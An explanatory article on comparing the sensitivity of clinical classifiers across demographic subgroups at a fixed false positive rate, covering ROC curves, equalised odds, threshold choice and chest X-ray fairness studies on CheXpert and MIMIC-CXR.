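# Comparing subgroup sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate in clinical classifiers, and the limits of Youden's J

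## Scores, thresholds and error rates in a clinical classifier

A clinical classifier sorts patients into those who probably have a condition and those who probably do not. Many recent ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and work directly from medical images. A classifier that does well on average can still miss more illness in one demographic group than in another, so researchers test it group by group. A common method is to fix in advance the share of healthy patients the classifier may flag by mistake, then compare its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it finds, across groups such as Black and White patients. Many studies also report Youden's J, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Much of the published evidence concerns chest X-rays.

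### From an image to a yes or no

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) shows the X-rays of a patient with a build-up of fluid around both lungs, known as bilateral pleural effusion. A DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network with 121 layers, processes each image at 320 by 320 pixels and outputs 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each label in the training data. The number for effusion was 0.936 on this patient's frontal view and 0.939 on the side view. When there are two views, the procedure keeps the higher number, so the patient's score is 0.939.

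To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags a patient. The classifier would flag this patient at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.95, although the patient's lungs and the network are the same in both cases.

A score of 0.939 corresponds to a 94% chance of effusion only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that about 94 of every 100 patients with that score have the condition. Thresholding does not require calibration, only that sick patients tend to score higher than healthy ones.

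### Counting the errors

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray, that 200 of them have an effusion, and that a classifier with a fixed threshold gives these results:

| | Effusion | No effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 160 | 330 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 640 | 670 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, here 170 of 200, or 0.85. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 640 of 800, or 0.80. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients it flags, here 160 of 800, or 0.20, which always equals one minus specificity.

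All of these except prevalence are calculated down a column. Positive predictive value is calculated along the top row: of the 330 flagged patients, 170 have an effusion, which gives 0.52. It is easy to confuse the FPR with the share of flags that are wrong. In this table the FPR is 20%, but nearly half of the flags are wrong.

Now change the prevalence and nothing else, so that sick patients score just as sick patients did before, and healthy patients likewise.

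| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | TPR | FPR | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34 of 40 | 192 of 960 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 170 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 340 of 400 | 120 of 600 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Sensitivity, specificity and FPR stay put, because each of them looks only at the sick or only at the healthy. Positive predictive value mixes the two, in proportions that prevalence sets. With π for prevalence,

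positive predictive value = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

Two groups with different amounts of disease can have identical error rates even though the share of flags that are correct differs widely between them, which is a large part of the reason for comparing groups by TPR and FPR. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied classifiers that flag an X-ray as free of disease. Female and younger patients mostly had higher FPRs, but the share of flags that were wrong tended to be lower for these same patients. The study attributes the difference to prevalence.

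The two kinds of error harm patients differently. A patient the classifier misses may go untreated, or may wait too long if the hospital uses the result to decide whom to see first. A false alarm causes extra tests and worry, but, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out, it at least brings the patient to a clinician who can use other symptoms and data to correct the mistake.

### Moving the threshold

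The table of 1,000 patients describes one threshold. The table below covers every threshold for ten patients, five with an effusion and five without, listed from highest score to lowest. In each row, the last two columns give the rates that result from setting the threshold at that patient's score.

| Score | Effusion? | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.88 | yes | 0.4 | 0.0 |
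| 0.76 | no | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.71 | yes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.48 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.32 | yes | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.27 | no | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | no | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.06 | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each row is an operating point, a pair of TPR and FPR. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, starting from the corner where the classifier flags nobody. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged sick patient raises the curve by a fifth, and each newly flagged healthy patient moves it a fifth to the right. A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up the left side and then across the top. Scores that carried no information would give a curve close to the diagonal.

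Three of the thresholds have an FPR of 0.2, with sensitivities from 0.4 to 0.8. If that FPR is acceptable, the best choice is the lowest of the three thresholds, 0.55, which detects four of the five effusions. With so few healthy patients, no threshold gives an FPR of 0.1.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve as one number, the chance that a random sick patient scores above a random healthy one. The ten patients make 25 such pairs. The healthy patient at 0.76 outscores three sick patients and the one at 0.48 outscores one, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 for real networks detecting pleural effusion in two large collections of X-rays.

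AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not involve a threshold. This makes it useful for comparing networks, but a clinic cannot tell from a good AUC how many patients it will miss once it picks a threshold.

### Equal rates as a standard of fairness

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the two error rates into definitions of fair treatment. Write Y = 1 for a patient who has the condition and Y = 0 for one who does not, Ŷ = 1 for a flag, and A for the patient's group. Equalised odds is the requirement that, for any two groups a and b,

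A classifier has the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in subgroups a and b when Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y) for y = 1 and for y = 0. Here A is the patient's subgroup, Y is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, and Ŷ is the classifier's prediction of Y. The equation compares sensitivity when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0.

Equalised odds requires the groups to have the same TPR (the y = 1 condition) and the same FPR (the y = 0 condition). Equal opportunity requires only the same TPR. If a classifier finds 85% of effusions in both of two groups but wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients in one and 30% in the other, it meets equal opportunity but not equalised odds. The paper illustrates equal opportunity with lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In the clinic,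 the classifier should be equally likely to find an effusion in patients who have one, whatever their group.

Hardt and colleagues contrast these definitions with demographic parity, an older idea that requires the classifier to flag the same share of every group. Parity works badly for disease. If 41% of one group and 33% of another have an effusion, a perfect classifier would flag 41% and 33%, which violates parity. It would still satisfy equalised odds, since its TPR would be 1 and its FPR 0 in both groups.

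The definitions extend to scores. If sick patients' scores have the same distribution in every group, and healthy patients' scores do too, then every shared threshold satisfies equalised odds. Otherwise, the gaps in error rates between groups can depend on the threshold.

Hardt and colleagues explicitly set sampling error aside and treated the true rates as known, which is a generous assumption for a group with few patients. Their definitions also take the label Y as given, which is questionable for chest X-rays because of where the labels come from.

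### CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

Much of the work on subgroups uses images from two public collections. Irvin and colleagues assembled CheXpert from inpatient and outpatient X-rays at Stanford Hospital. MIMIC-CXR covers patients admitted to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. The next table gives percentages of patients in the copies of the data that Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*.

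| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2002–2017 | 2011–2016 |
| X-rays | 224,316 | 377,110 |
| Patients | 65,240 | 65,379 |
| Female | 44.5% | 51.9% |
| White | 56.2% | 64.1% |
| Black | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Asian | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Race unknown | 28.2% | 15.3% |

According to Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, race is missing for around 100,000 X-rays in MIMIC-CXR because the Boston hospital recorded it only for patients who went on to intensive care. Comparisons by race in this dataset therefore probably overrepresent sicker patients.

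Studies of race usually drop the unknowns and the smallest groups. The published version of the Glocker study, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, kept White, Asian and Black patients only: 42,884 people with 127,118 scans from CheXpert, and 43,209 people with 183,207 scans from MIMIC-CXR. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a 2026 study, *AI alignment in medical imaging*, made the same restriction. In the Glocker samples, counting scans and not patients, the groups look like this:

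| | CheXpert: White | Asian | Black | MIMIC-CXR: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all scans | 78% | 15% | 7% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Female | 40% | 43% | 49% | 43% | 44% | 60% |
| Pleural effusion | 41% | 42% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 16% |
| No finding | 8% | 9% | 10% | 29% | 31% | 38% |

The labels in the last two rows matter most for what follows. For nearly all of these scans, they come from a rule-based labeller by Irvin and colleagues, which searches the summary section of each radiologist's report for phrases naming a condition. It classifies each mention as negative ("no evidence of"), uncertain ("may represent") or, if no rule for negation or uncertainty applies, positive. One positive mention makes the whole study positive for that condition. The labeller assigns "No finding" to a study when it has marked no disease as positive or uncertain. Flagging a scan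 for "No finding" therefore classifies the patient as healthy, and a false positive is a patient whose illness was missed.

A report that never mentions effusion gets a blank label for it, and researchers have to decide how to treat that label. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues counted every label that was not positive as negative. A 2026 study, *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, left out blank and uncertain labels. The choice changes which patients count as negative, and therefore the FPR.

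Johnson and colleagues tested the labeller against a radiologist's hand labels for 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, using F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. F1 was 0.97 for detecting a mention of pleural effusion but 0.51 for recognising that the radiologist was unsure about an effusion, though the second figure is based on just 18 cases. For "No finding", F1 was 0.53. The labeller gave that label to 26 of the 30 reports that the radiologist had marked that way, but also to 42 others, so its positive predictive value was 0.38. Johnson and colleagues had deliberately chosen a sample rich in disease, so "No finding" was rare, and predictive value falls with prevalence. If the error rates were the same in the full dataset, where about a third of studies carry the label, the formula above would give a positive predictive value of about 0.87.

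Automatic labels can agree closely with radiologists' reports but much less with what radiologists see in the images. In *CheXpert Plus*, a re-release of the Stanford data with the reports and fuller demographic records, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) compared several sets of automatic labels with two panels of radiologists. The best F1 was 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports and 0.44 against radiologists who had looked only at the images. Both figures average over all 14 labels, including rare ones, and the image comparison used 154 studies, so the result for effusion alone may well be better. Still, sensitivity on these datasets mostly measures agreement with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. Irvin and colleagues tested their network on 500 studies, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth, and obtained an AUC of 0.97 for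 effusion. Glocker and colleagues obtained 0.87 on CheXpert with labels from reports. The networks and the patients also differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the labels alone.

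## Fixing the threshold at a target false positive rate

To compare groups at a chosen FPR, researchers must find the threshold that produces it. Glocker and colleagues, for example, set each classifier's threshold to give an FPR of 0.20 across all patients combined.

### The procedure

Suppose 1,000 patients have no effusion and the target FPR is 20%. We sort these patients by score, from highest to lowest, and use the 200th score as the threshold. Unless several patients tie at that score, the classifier flags exactly 200 of these patients. The TPR at a 20% FPR is the share of patients with an effusion who score at or above the same threshold.

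In symbols, let F₀(t) be the share of patients without the condition who score below t, and F₁(t) the same share for patients with it. For a target FPR of α,

t = F₀⁻¹(1 − α) and TPR = 1 − F₁(t).

As α goes from 0 to 1, the pairs of α and TPR trace the ROC curve, so the procedure gives the height of the curve at the chosen α.

With few healthy patients, several thresholds can give the target FPR but different TPRs, as in the earlier table of ten. With 1,000 healthy patients, neighbouring scores are usually so close together that the choice among these thresholds hardly changes the TPR.

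"Healthy" here means only that a patient does not have the condition being classified. In the CheXpert test set that Glocker and colleagues used, 22,730 of 38,240 scans have no effusion, but only 3,316 are labelled "No finding". At least 85% of the scans that determine the threshold for effusion therefore come from patients with some other disease, or a suspected one.

### Why the threshold should come from validation data

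A hospital has to fix its threshold before it knows which of its future patients are healthy. Researchers can imitate this by dividing their patients into three sets. They train the network on the training set, choose the threshold on the validation set, and then measure error rates on the test set. If the target FPR is 20%, the FPR on the test set might be 18% or 23%, and a hospital would face the same kind of deviation from its target. If the researchers choose the threshold on the test set instead, the FPR there is 20% by construction.

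In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) set out principles they developed with an AI task group of the UK National Screening Committee. They warn that running many versions of a system on one test set and keeping the best inflates its measured accuracy, which they compare to running many statistical tests and reporting only the significant ones. They also ask researchers to justify their thresholds and specify them in advance.

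Glocker and colleagues do not say which set they used to choose their thresholds, but it was probably the test set. When they ran a network trained on the Boston scans on the Stanford test scans, its FPR for "No finding" was 0.21 for women and 0.19 for men, which again averages about 0.20. A threshold chosen on the Boston scans would probably not have given an average so close to the target. Choosing the threshold on the test set has little effect on their comparison of groups, because a single threshold based on more than 20,000 scans varies little by chance. It would matter more with a few hundred healthy patients, whose highest scores vary a good deal by chance.

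In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) chose their thresholds on validation images and did not change them afterwards, but they fixed sensitivity rather than the false positive rate. Their threshold is the 20th percentile of the scores of images that show the finding, so sensitivity on the validation set is 0.80. This makes sense for a hospital that has decided how many cases it can accept missing and wants to know how many false alarms will result.

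### Putting classifiers on the same footing

Two networks' scores can be on different scales, so that 0.4 is high for one and ordinary for the other. If each network's threshold is set to give an FPR of 20%, the difference in scale no longer matters, and the network with the higher TPR is better at that FPR.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared four classifiers on CheXpert, setting each one's threshold to give an FPR of 0.20 for the whole patient sample. Three of them used the output of a foundation model, a large network that its developers had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays so that others could adapt it to new tasks. The fourth was an ordinary DenseNet-121. They measured performance with Youden's J, which for the whole sample is the TPR minus 0.20. The three classifiers built on the foundation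 model did worse than the DenseNet-121, and their performance varied more between groups.

Glocker and colleagues correctly note that a fixed target makes deviations between subgroups immediately visible, but these deviations can be in the TPR or the FPR. A single threshold guarantees an FPR of 20% only across all patients combined, and a group with an FPR of 16% is at a different point on its ROC curve from a group with 21%. The TPRs of two groups can be compared in the same sense as those of two networks only if both groups are at the target FPR.

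### False alarms as a budget

In screening, most people are healthy, so the FPR largely determines the workload. Suppose 50 of 10,000 people have a disease. A test produces about 500 false alarms at an FPR of 5% and 1,990 at 20%. Perfect sensitivity would add only 50 true positives to either number. A clinic that can do 600 follow-up examinations can use the test at 5% but not at 20%.

Public health bodies write such limits into their standards. England's screening programme for Down's syndrome judges its tests by the detection rate, which is sensitivity, and the screen positive rate, which is the share of all screened women who get a positive result (*Fetal Anomaly Screening Programme Standards Data Report 2016 17*). The screen positive rate is close to the FPR because few pregnancies are affected. The standard for the combined test is a detection rate above 90% with fewer than 2% of women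 screening positive, and the figures for the quadruple test are 75% and 3% (Primary Care Notebook, *Down's screening (part of the Fetal Anomaly Screening Programme)*).

Results in practice were more modest. The *Antenatal screening standards data report 1 April 2017 to 31 March 2018* reports a screen positive rate of 2.9% for Down's, Edwards' and Patau's syndromes together, and says the combined test detected 82.1% of cases the year before. The programme has since revised its standards, effective April 2026, according to *Fetal anomaly screening supporting information* (2026).

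Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, has used a similar rule to decide which tests to cover. The *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* (2021) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets out the case for covering blood tests for colorectal cancer. Under the final decision, a test needed a sensitivity of at least 74% and a specificity of at least 90%, according to XIFIN's *Billing Beat*, a trade newsletter. A test with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity would fail, but it would probably pass if its developer could raise the threshold slightly. In effect, the rule requires the ROC curve to reach 74% sensitivity by an FPR of 10%. CMS's *National Coverage Determination 210.3* (2026) describes a more general Medicare rule for non-invasive biomarker tests, which has applied since June 2026.

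The budget argument is weaker for the hospital X-rays in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, where at least a quarter of the scans show an effusion and doctors ordered every scan for a reason. False alarms can still cause harm there. NHSX's *Operating Point*, a British health service page about a chest X-ray classifier for COVID-19, recommends keeping them low so that triage stays efficient and patients avoid unnecessary stress.

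### Two rival rules: 0.5 and maximum F1

Because the threshold depends only on healthy patients' scores, it stays where it is when the share of sick patients changes. Neither of the two obvious alternatives has this property in general. One is to flag everyone with a score of at least 0.5. The other is to choose the threshold with the highest F1, which in terms of counts is

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

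To see the difference, suppose healthy patients' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1, and sick patients' scores are normally distributed with mean 1.68 and the same SD. Networks produce scores on an unbounded scale like this before converting them to numbers between 0 and 1. For the 0.5 rule, assume the conversion is well calibrated at each prevalence.

| Rule | FPR at 40% prevalence | TPR | FPR at 10% prevalence | TPR |
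|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target FPR of 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Maximum F1 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Calibrated score of at least 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

When the disease is rarer, the classifier separates sick from healthy patients just as well, but its sensitivity falls from 0.81 to 0.56 if the threshold is chosen to maximise F1, and from 0.73 to 0.32 under the 0.5 rule. Someone who compared two hospitals using these rules could mistake a difference in prevalence for a difference in classifier quality.

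The 0.5 rule is even less predictable when scores are not calibrated. Developers often give the rarer class more weight in training, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, so that the classifier learns as if half of the patients were sick. In the example, this weighting would move the 0.5 rule to an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.80 at either prevalence, without changing how the classifier ranks the patients.

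Another drawback of F1 for medicine is that it counts false positives and false negatives equally. Chalkidou and colleagues point out that this is often wrong for screening, where a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are not equally harmful. A target FPR does not settle the relative harm of the two errors either, but setting one requires stating how many false alarms are acceptable.

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the F1 rule. For each of 14 labels, it chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data and then compared TPRs between groups. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest TPR averaged 0.23 across the labels and reached 0.44 for pneumonia. These large gaps are hard to interpret without the FPRs, because a group can have a high TPR either because the classifier detects disease well in that group or because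 it flags more of the group's patients, whether or not they have the disease. The operating point also differs between labels, so the gap for pneumonia is not directly comparable with the gap for effusion.

The rule for setting the threshold can change how fair a classifier appears, even within a single study. *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a training method meant to make classifiers fairer. On a set of eye scans for glaucoma, with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, its measure of departure from equalised odds was 14.5 percentage points between racial groups. At 90% specificity, the sensitivities were 67% for Asian patients, 68% for Black patients and 66% for White patients. Part of the contrast arises because equalised odds also covers differences in FPR.

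The independence from prevalence holds only if patients without the condition score similarly in different places, and they may not. Most patients without an effusion in CheXpert have something else wrong with them, and some of those problems may look like an effusion to a network. In a population of mostly healthy people, the same threshold might flag far fewer than 20%. Chalkidou and colleagues call the general problem spectrum bias, and recommend test sets with the full range of healthy, benign and diseased cases that the system will meet in use.

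### When ROC curves cross

The patients in the example above are group A. Group D's healthy patients have the same score distribution as group A's, but its sick patients' scores have a mean of 2.2 and an SD of 1.8. This spread could arise if some people in group D reach the hospital late, with disease that is obvious on an X-ray, and others come early, with disease that hardly shows. Since the healthy scores are the same, any threshold gives both groups the same FPR, and their TPRs are fully comparable.

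| FPR | Threshold | TPR, group A | TPR, group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

At an FPR of 5%, the classifier misses 49 of every 100 sick patients in group A and 38 in group D. At an FPR of 40%, it misses 8 in group A and 14 in group D. The ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 15%, where both groups have a TPR of 0.74. At a strict threshold, group D does better because its obvious cases score very high. At a lenient threshold, group A does better because nearly all its sick patients score above the threshold, while the subtle cases in group D still score like healthy people.

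A study with a target FPR of 20% would conclude that the classifier serves group D slightly worse, and a study with a target of 10% (90% specificity) would conclude the opposite. Each would be right about its own operating point. Fixing sensitivity instead leads to the same problem. At a TPR of 0.80, group A has the lower FPR (20% against 25%), but at 0.60, group D does (4% against 8%). The AUC does not solve the problem either, because it is higher for group A (0.88 against 0.86) even though the classifier performs better for group D at the strict thresholds that some clinics would use exclusively.

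The example is invented, and real curves may cross less clearly or not at all. Glocker and colleagues describe the curves of the racial groups they studied as similar in shape. But readers cannot detect a crossing from a single operating point, so researchers who report one TPR per group should also show the curves, or at least repeat the comparison at a second target false positive rate.

### Why 20%?

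Glocker and colleagues explain why they use a common target but give no clinical reason for setting it at 20%. This target does have some practical advantages. Their networks miss roughly 15 to 25% of effusions at this point, so the two error rates are similar. It also leaves enough false positives to estimate the rate reliably. The Asian patients in the MIMIC-CXR test set have about 1,500 scans without an effusion, so an FPR of 20% is about 300 scans. An FPR of 2% would be about 30, and a few scans more or less would change the rate noticeably.

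This does not make 20% a sensible false positive rate for a clinic. The English standards for Down's syndrome screening allow 2 or 3% of women to screen positive, and the Medicare rule for blood tests allowed an FPR of 10%. If 1% of people had an effusion and a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.84 flagged 20% of those without one, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. A rate of 20% is easier to defend among hospital patients. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, where effusion is common, it would produce about 8,300 false positives and 11,500 true positives.

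In recent work, Zubair and colleagues use a stricter threshold, reporting sensitivity at 90% specificity (an FPR of 10%) for men and women on CheXpert. With their method, sensitivity averaged over 13 labels was 46.9% for men and 46.6% for women. The gap is only 0.3 percentage points, but on average the classifier misses more than half of the positive cases in both groups. Averaging over labels can also hide gaps that favor men for some diseases and women for others.

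The right target FPR depends on how the classifier will be used. Chalkidou and colleagues give the example of diabetic eye screening. If a classifier decides which images a human grader never sees, sensitivity matters more than specificity and a fairly high FPR is acceptable. A classifier that sends people straight to an invasive test would need a low FPR. Lotfinia and colleagues, whose own sensitivity of 0.80 is as conventional a choice as a 20% FPR, call for further comparisons at clinically chosen thresholds. Until those exist, a 20% FPR is best treated as a convenient point for comparing classifiers, and a sensitivity gap between subgroups there as evidence about that point on the ROC curve.

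### Which error the target fixes

A false positive for effusion is a false alarm, but a false positive for "No finding" is a missed illness. True positives, true negatives and false negatives also have different meanings for the two labels.

| | Pleural effusion | No finding |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | An effusion found | A healthy patient cleared |
| False positive | A patient without an effusion flagged | A sick patient called healthy |
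| False negative | An effusion missed | A healthy patient not cleared |
| What a target FPR of 20% fixes | The overall rate of false alarms | The overall rate of underdiagnosis |

"Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate" therefore describes two different comparisons. For effusion, the rate of false alarms is held constant, and sensitivity measures how much of the disease the classifier finds in each group. For "No finding", a false positive is a missed disease, so the rate of missed disease is held constant and sensitivity measures how many healthy people the classifier clears. A high TPR for "No finding" means that more of a group's healthy members avoid further tests, but it doesn't measure how the classifier performs on the sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore left "No finding" out when they counted how often each group had a low TPR in *CheXclusion*.

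The change of meaning also affects which targets are reasonable. A hospital might accept false alarms for 20% of patients without an effusion, but it would probably be much less willing to let a classifier call 20% of its sick patients healthy. In the CheXpert test set, 34,924 scans come from patients whose reports mention a disease or a possible one. At an FPR of 20%, the network calls about 7,000 of these scans clear, while correctly clearing about 2,600 others. Nearly three out of four "healthy" results would therefore be wrong, mainly because so few of the Stanford scans are free of disease.

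For this label, a false positive is a scan with disease that the network calls healthy, so the comparison of FPR across groups matters most to sick patients. The target controls only the overall FPR. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, that rate was 20%, but Glocker and colleagues found that the FPR was 17% for Asian patients, 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients.

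## One threshold for everyone, or one false positive rate for every group

Glocker and colleagues chose a single threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate across all patients together, which allowed the rates in individual groups to range from 17% to 25%. They could instead have set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group had a 20% rate. Researchers describe both procedures as comparing sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate, but the two can give different answers, even about which group a classifier serves worse.

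### What a shared threshold holds fixed

With a shared threshold, the overall FPR is an average of the group FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the healthy patients:

overall FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …, where w = healthy patients in the group / all healthy patients.

For pleural effusion in the CheXpert test set, the numbers are:

| | White | Asian | Black | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans without an effusion | 17,692 | 3,189 | 1,849 | 22,730 |
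| Share of these scans | 78% | 14% | 8% | 100% |
| FPR | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The overall FPR is 0.78 × 0.21 + 0.14 × 0.19 + 0.08 × 0.16, or 0.20. Black patients account for only 8% of the negative scans, so their FPR has little effect on the overall rate. If the network flagged none of their 1,849 negative scans, the overall FPR would still be 0.19, and if it flagged 40% of them, the overall FPR would be 0.22. In practice, the target controls the rate for White patients, while the rates for the other groups depend on how their scores are distributed.

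The network finds 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients. It also raises fewer false alarms in Black patients, so its lower sensitivity could mean either that it is worse at recognizing their effusions or that it flags them less often.

### Lower scores or worse separation

Three invented groups show the difference. In group A, from the previous section, healthy patients' scores have a mean of 0 and sick patients' scores have a mean of 1.68, both with an SD of 1. Group B has a score shift, so both sick and healthy patients score 0.3 lower than in A. In group C, healthy patients score as they do in A, but the sick patients' mean is only 1.3, so there is less separation. We assume that A is by far the largest group, which keeps the shared threshold at 0.84.

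| Group | FPR, shared threshold | TPR, shared threshold | Own threshold for 20% FPR | TPR, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

B and C have similar gaps in sensitivity under the shared threshold. Setting each group's threshold to give the same false positive rate closes B's gap, because the classifier ranks B's patients exactly as well as A's, but C's gap remains. Finding 80% of the sick patients in C requires lowering the threshold to 0.46, and the classifier then flags 32% of the healthy ones.

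The shared threshold can also hide poor separation. If every score in group C were 0.38 higher, sensitivity at the threshold of 0.84 would be 0.80, the same as in group A. A study that reported only sensitivity would find no gap and miss the problem, which shows up in group C's FPR of 0.32.

A group's results at a shared threshold also depend on the mix of groups in the dataset. If group B had as many healthy patients as group A, the threshold for an overall FPR of 20% would fall to 0.70. Sensitivity would rise from 0.80 to 0.84 in A and from 0.70 to 0.75 in B, although neither the classifier nor any patient's score had changed. With group-specific thresholds, sensitivity stays at 0.80 in both groups whatever the mix.

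Comparing groups at a shared threshold detects differences in the errors patients would experience at a clinic that uses one threshold, whatever causes those differences. Comparing them at equal FPRs detects differences in how well the classifier tells sick from healthy patients at that FPR on each group's ROC curve. It cannot detect a pure shift in scores, because matching the FPRs removes the shift.

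AUC doesn't detect such a shift either, because the shift leaves the ranking within a group unchanged. Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) warn that subgroup AUCs can mask important disparities for this reason in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*. They call the behaviour over-diagnostic when a group's TPR and FPR are both high, and under-diagnostic when both are low, as in group B.

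The published rates allow a rough check of which kind of gap the chest X-ray networks have. If sick and healthy scores are normal with equal SDs, as in groups A to C, a single operating point determines the whole ROC curve. The sensitivity at an FPR of 20% is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR) + Φ⁻¹(0.20)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Applied to the effusion results from Glocker and colleagues, this gives:

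| | Shared threshold: FPR | TPR | Estimated TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert: White | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert: Asian | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| CheXpert: Black | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR: White | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| MIMIC-CXR: Asian | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MIMIC-CXR: Black | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

In CheXpert, the six-point gap between White and Black patients disappears. In MIMIC-CXR, a five-point deficit for Black patients becomes a lead of about two points. The estimates start from rounded figures, and the 95% confidence interval for Black patients' TPR in CheXpert runs from 0.68 to 0.74, so differences of two or three points mean little. The normal assumption seems to work well here, since the curves it implies have AUCs within 0.01 of the published ones. Most of the gap seems to be the same kind as group B's. Glocker and colleagues also concluded that most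 of the shifts they saw reflected different rather than worse performance across groups. Black patients with an effusion are still more likely than White patients with one to go unflagged at the shared threshold.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

*Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) examines the same problem with prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in blood to screen for prostate cancer. Older men tend to have more PSA, with or without cancer, so a single threshold gives them a much higher false positive rate. Men with cancer also tend to be older, so part of PSA's apparent accuracy comes from age. An ROC curve for all men together therefore makes PSA look more accurate than it is.

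Their remedy is a curve that adjusts for a covariate, meaning any characteristic that might affect the scores, such as age or hospital. For a target FPR of α, each group z gets the threshold t(z) that flags a share α of its own healthy members. The height of the adjusted curve is the share of all sick patients who score above their own group's threshold:

AROC(α) = v₁ × TPR₁(α) + v₂ × TPR₂(α) + …, where v = sick patients in the group / all sick patients.

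The weights come from the sick this time, whereas the weights for the overall FPR came from the healthy.

*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) calculates the same quantity with percentiles. It compares each sick patient's score with the scores of healthy people in the same group, much as a growth chart compares a child with others of the same age. A score of 0.84 is at the 80th percentile of healthy people in group A and the 87th in group B. The adjusted sensitivity at a 20% FPR is the share of sick patients who score above the 80th percentile for their group. For a covariate like age, a regression model can predict the distribution of healthy scores at each age, so patients don't have to be divided into age bands.

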